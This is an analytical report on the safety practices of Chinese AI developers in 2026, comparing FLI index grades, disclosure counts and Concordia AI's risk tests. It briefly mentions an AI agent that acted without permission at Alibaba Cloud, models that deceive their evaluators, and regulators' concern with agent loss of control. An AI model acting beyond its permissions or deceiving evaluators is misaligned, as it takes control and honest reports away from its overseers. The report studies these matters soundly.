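The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Institute staff used model cards, research papers, news reports and benchmark results, and sent each company a 35-question survey. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

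Three of the nine companies are Chinese.

| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic (top overall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
| Overall, summer 2026 | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) |
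| Overall, winter 2025 | D | D- | D | C+ |

All three did best on current harms, a category that covers safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking and publicly reported incidents. China has binding rules on several of these. All three failed risk assessment, where the experts looked for tests of abilities such as hacking and self-replication. Companies that did little more than the law required would probably get grades like these. But the American company xAI also failed overall, and the French company Mistral came last.

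Z.ai's and DeepSeek's grades fell after the winter edition. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had noted that Z.ai was sharing more about how it assesses risk, so its lower grade is a little surprising. The institute added two indicators and one expert between the editions, which could explain a small drop even if nothing changed at the company. The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to be meaningful.

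None of the three had published a frontier safety framework by June 2026, so presumably none had done so by late 2025. At least 12 companies worldwide had published one by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). In this domain the three got credit mainly for safety commitments they had signed, which one expert dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a little more credit for having dedicated safety teams.

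The institute advised all three companies, in the same words, to publish a framework, stop deferring passively to regulation, and set up a whistleblower policy. It described leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". The identical wording suggests the experts had little evidence on how the three companies differ.

The experts thought Alibaba Cloud disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and that it had properly handled an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. TC260 added this kind of behaviour to the framework's list of inherent risks three months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, so Alibaba Cloud's disclosures came before that change.

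Alibaba also helped with version 2.0 of the framework, yet it scored no better than Z.ai. This is only one comparison, but it does not suggest that companies that worked on the framework have stronger safety practices. The index does not cover Huawei and Ant Group, which have written more than most companies about agent risks, or ByteDance and Moonshot AI.

### What a low grade can hide

The institute admits it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. If DeepSeek completed a private frontier evaluation in 2025, as the South China Morning Post reported, the experts couldn't have given the company any credit for it.

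Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not. This counted against those two companies in two ways, because the experts had less information about them and because answering the survey is itself an indicator.

Some other indicators suit foreign companies better. Under information sharing, the institute checks whether a company reports to the G7's Hiroshima process, and whether it has signed the European Union's code of practice, joined the Seoul commitments or endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a temporary ban on superintelligence. It does not list the Chinese industry alliance's safety commitments, which all three companies signed.

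The institute tried to correct for such differences. It gave the experts a summary of Chinese law for each domain and warned them that a fair comparison is difficult. American companies often make voluntary promises, while Chinese companies more often face draft rules and standards that are not yet in force, and it isn't obvious whether companies are likelier to honour the promises or the drafts. The summary on risk assessment includes version 2.0 of TC260's framework, as a sign that Beijing plans to write national standards on frontier risks. But none of the 37 indicators concerns whether a company applies the framework. A developer that followed it fully could still do badly, since the experts want measurable thresholds and TC260 sets none.

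The panel could draw on Chinese sources, because one of its seven experts, Yi Zeng, is a professor at Renmin University and heads a Beijing institute for AI safety. A Chinese company could still object that foreign assessors mostly read English and might overlook documents such as the alliance members' safety practices, which CAICT published on a Chinese website. But those practices were too generic to earn the companies much credit even if assessors read them.

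Secrecy is a stronger objection to the grades than language, but only a partial one. Chinese providers carry out security assessments for the regulator that outsiders never see. These follow a national standard whose 31 risks include neither weapons nor loss of control. Seeing the assessments might raise a company's grade for current harms, but would probably do little for its grade in risk assessment. A company could defend itself better by pointing to a frontier risk test in Chinese that the institute had overlooked.

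Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. That outlook probably influenced the decision to make existential safety a whole domain, but it can't explain the gap between companies. The domain lowered every company's average, and without it the three Chinese companies would still trail Anthropic by a wide margin.

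The evidence is also old by the standards of 2026. The summer grades don't cover Z.ai's delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, the safety department ByteDance set up in October or DeepSeek's commissioned assessment, which came out in November.

### Counting disclosures

The research firm SemiAnalysis counted publications rather than assigning grades. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot and MiniMax, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety test results for 3.6% of them (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026, via Reuters).

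| Releases | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All models reviewed | 857 | 100% |
| With a published safety result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
| With such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| With no safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The 3.6 percent figure makes safety disclosure look worse than it is. The total averages about 95 releases per company, so it must include many minor versions that nobody would expect to have their own safety reports. It also goes back to 2021, when publishing such results was rare anywhere. SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so the figure doesn't show that they disclose less than American ones.

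Companies published only nine of the 31 results at or before launch, which is hard to excuse. They published the other 22 after people could already use the model, as DeepSeek did with R1. Some of these companies may have tested privately beforehand, but published results can influence users' decisions only if users see them in time, and outsiders can't check whether private tests influenced the companies' decisions.

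The count sets a rough upper limit on how much uptake of the framework anyone can verify. Even if all 31 results had used TC260's categories, there would be no public sign that testing of the other 826 models had used them.

### Concordia AI's tests of the models

Concordia AI tests models itself for its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform instead of relying on company disclosures. It uses benchmarks and red-teaming to assess misuse and loss of control. The platform covers 15 Chinese and foreign developers and tracks a Risk Index in cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Staff score a model's dangerous abilities separately from its safety, so a model can be rated riskier when its abilities grow and its safeguards stay the same.

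*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, which summarises the first results, reports that the highest Risk Index reached by any model rose over a year by 31 percent in cyber offence, 38 percent in biology, 17 percent in chemistry and 50 percent in loss of control. A single high-scoring model can raise this maximum, so the trends for each family of models are more informative about individual companies.

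| Model family | Country | Trend in the Risk Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) | United States | Low and stable in all four areas |
| Grok (xAI) | United States | Sharp rise in loss of control |
| DeepSeek, Qwen (Alibaba), MiniMax | China | Early spikes, then declines in cyber offence, biology and chemistry |
| Hunyuan (Tencent) | China | Steep rise in biology |

Nationality explains only part of this. No Chinese family was in the low and stable group, but three improved on misuse, with no matching decline in loss of control. An American company had the worst trend on loss of control.

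Concordia AI reported the same split for the first quarter of 2026, when safeguards against misuse improved but safety on loss of control stagnated. TC260 had made preventing loss of control a principle of its framework about half a year earlier. If Chinese companies had begun training their models with that principle in mind, some improvement might have appeared by then.

The stagnation is still weak evidence that Chinese companies ignored the framework. Half a year is a short time to change how a company trains its models, and the finding includes foreign models, whose developers have no reason to follow TC260. Deception is also a harder technical problem than misuse. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens and count the refusals, but nobody has an equally simple remedy for a model that deceives its evaluators.

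Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026. On 12 August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase may come from changes to the platform in the new version. These results are for frontier models in general, so they shouldn't count against Chinese developers in particular.

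For the assessment that DeepSeek commissioned, Concordia AI tested the August version of V4 Pro alongside Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous abilities than both the closed models and the best open-weight ones. With guardrails on, it was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. It was also more reluctant than the April version to argue for harmful positions, but still clearly less reluctant than the other models. Concordia AI concluded that weaker dangerous abilities don't necessarily make a model less risky to deploy, because the risk depends heavily on whether anyone switches the guardrails on.

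Tests like these show what a model does, but not why its developer made it that way. DeepSeek made V4 Pro safer between April and August 2026, and it may have been responding to TC260, European law, its customers or its own research. Both versions of the model predate version 3.0 of the framework, so that text did not influence the change.

DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's November assessment, and Concordia AI belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety, so it is not entirely neutral. But it published unflattering results about DeepSeek, and because it is a Chinese organisation, its finding on loss of control is hard to dismiss as a foreign assessment.

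### What people in Shanghai said

The best available evidence about the companies' motives comes from conversations at the World AI Conference in July 2026. Alvin Wang Graylin, who contributed to the Asia Society report on the conference, concluded that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, not as a research priority of their own. Developers told him that they follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. Loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. There was little interest in the risk of weapons misuse.

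Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. He therefore expected little support from the authorities for proposals about loss of control, and saw more promise in cooperation against people who misuse AI in cyber, biological and chemical fields.

These remarks fit the grades and the published tests well, but they come from an unstated number of unnamed people at one event. Some of them argued that American limits on chips leave laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. That may be true, but a company that wants the limits lifted would have a reason to say it either way.

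Paul Triolo, by contrast, saw a "major evolution" in Chinese thinking on AI safety in the same report. He was struck by Shanghai AI Laboratory, which treats safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development. The two accounts are compatible because Triolo mostly described research and evaluation bodies, while Graylin mostly described the companies. Triolo also found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand early access to models from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu, so China's evaluators could become very good without the companies having to change anything.

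### The regulator's warnings of 2026

Within two months, Graylin's view of the regulators looked less well supported. On 10 September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the biological risks of AI. Four days later, TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework.

The regulator had also gone beyond warnings in May 2026, when it issued guidelines on AI agents jointly with other bodies. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, developers are to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents and at recovering from it, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities, so the term probably refers to an agent malfunctioning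 rather than escaping human control, although the ability to interrupt an agent would be useful in either case.

Other signs from 2026 support Graylin. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that the authorities were building a safety benchmark to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. CAICT had added loss of control to its own benchmark in February, but CAICT is a think tank. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, a warning that Chinese developers could accept without examining their own models.

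A regulator can worry about loss of control and still focus most of its enforcement on content. The Future of Life Institute told its experts that, as of June, no binding national rule in China explicitly addressed frontier risks. If laboratories do treat safety as a matter of compliance, the September warnings will change their testing only when a standard or security assessment requires it.

Since Graylin's conversations in July, three companies have done more than the rules required, so his description may already be out of date for them. Z.ai and Moonshot limited releases because of hacking risks, and ByteDance cited weapons risks as a reason for its new department. None is known to have cited the regulator's warnings as its reason.
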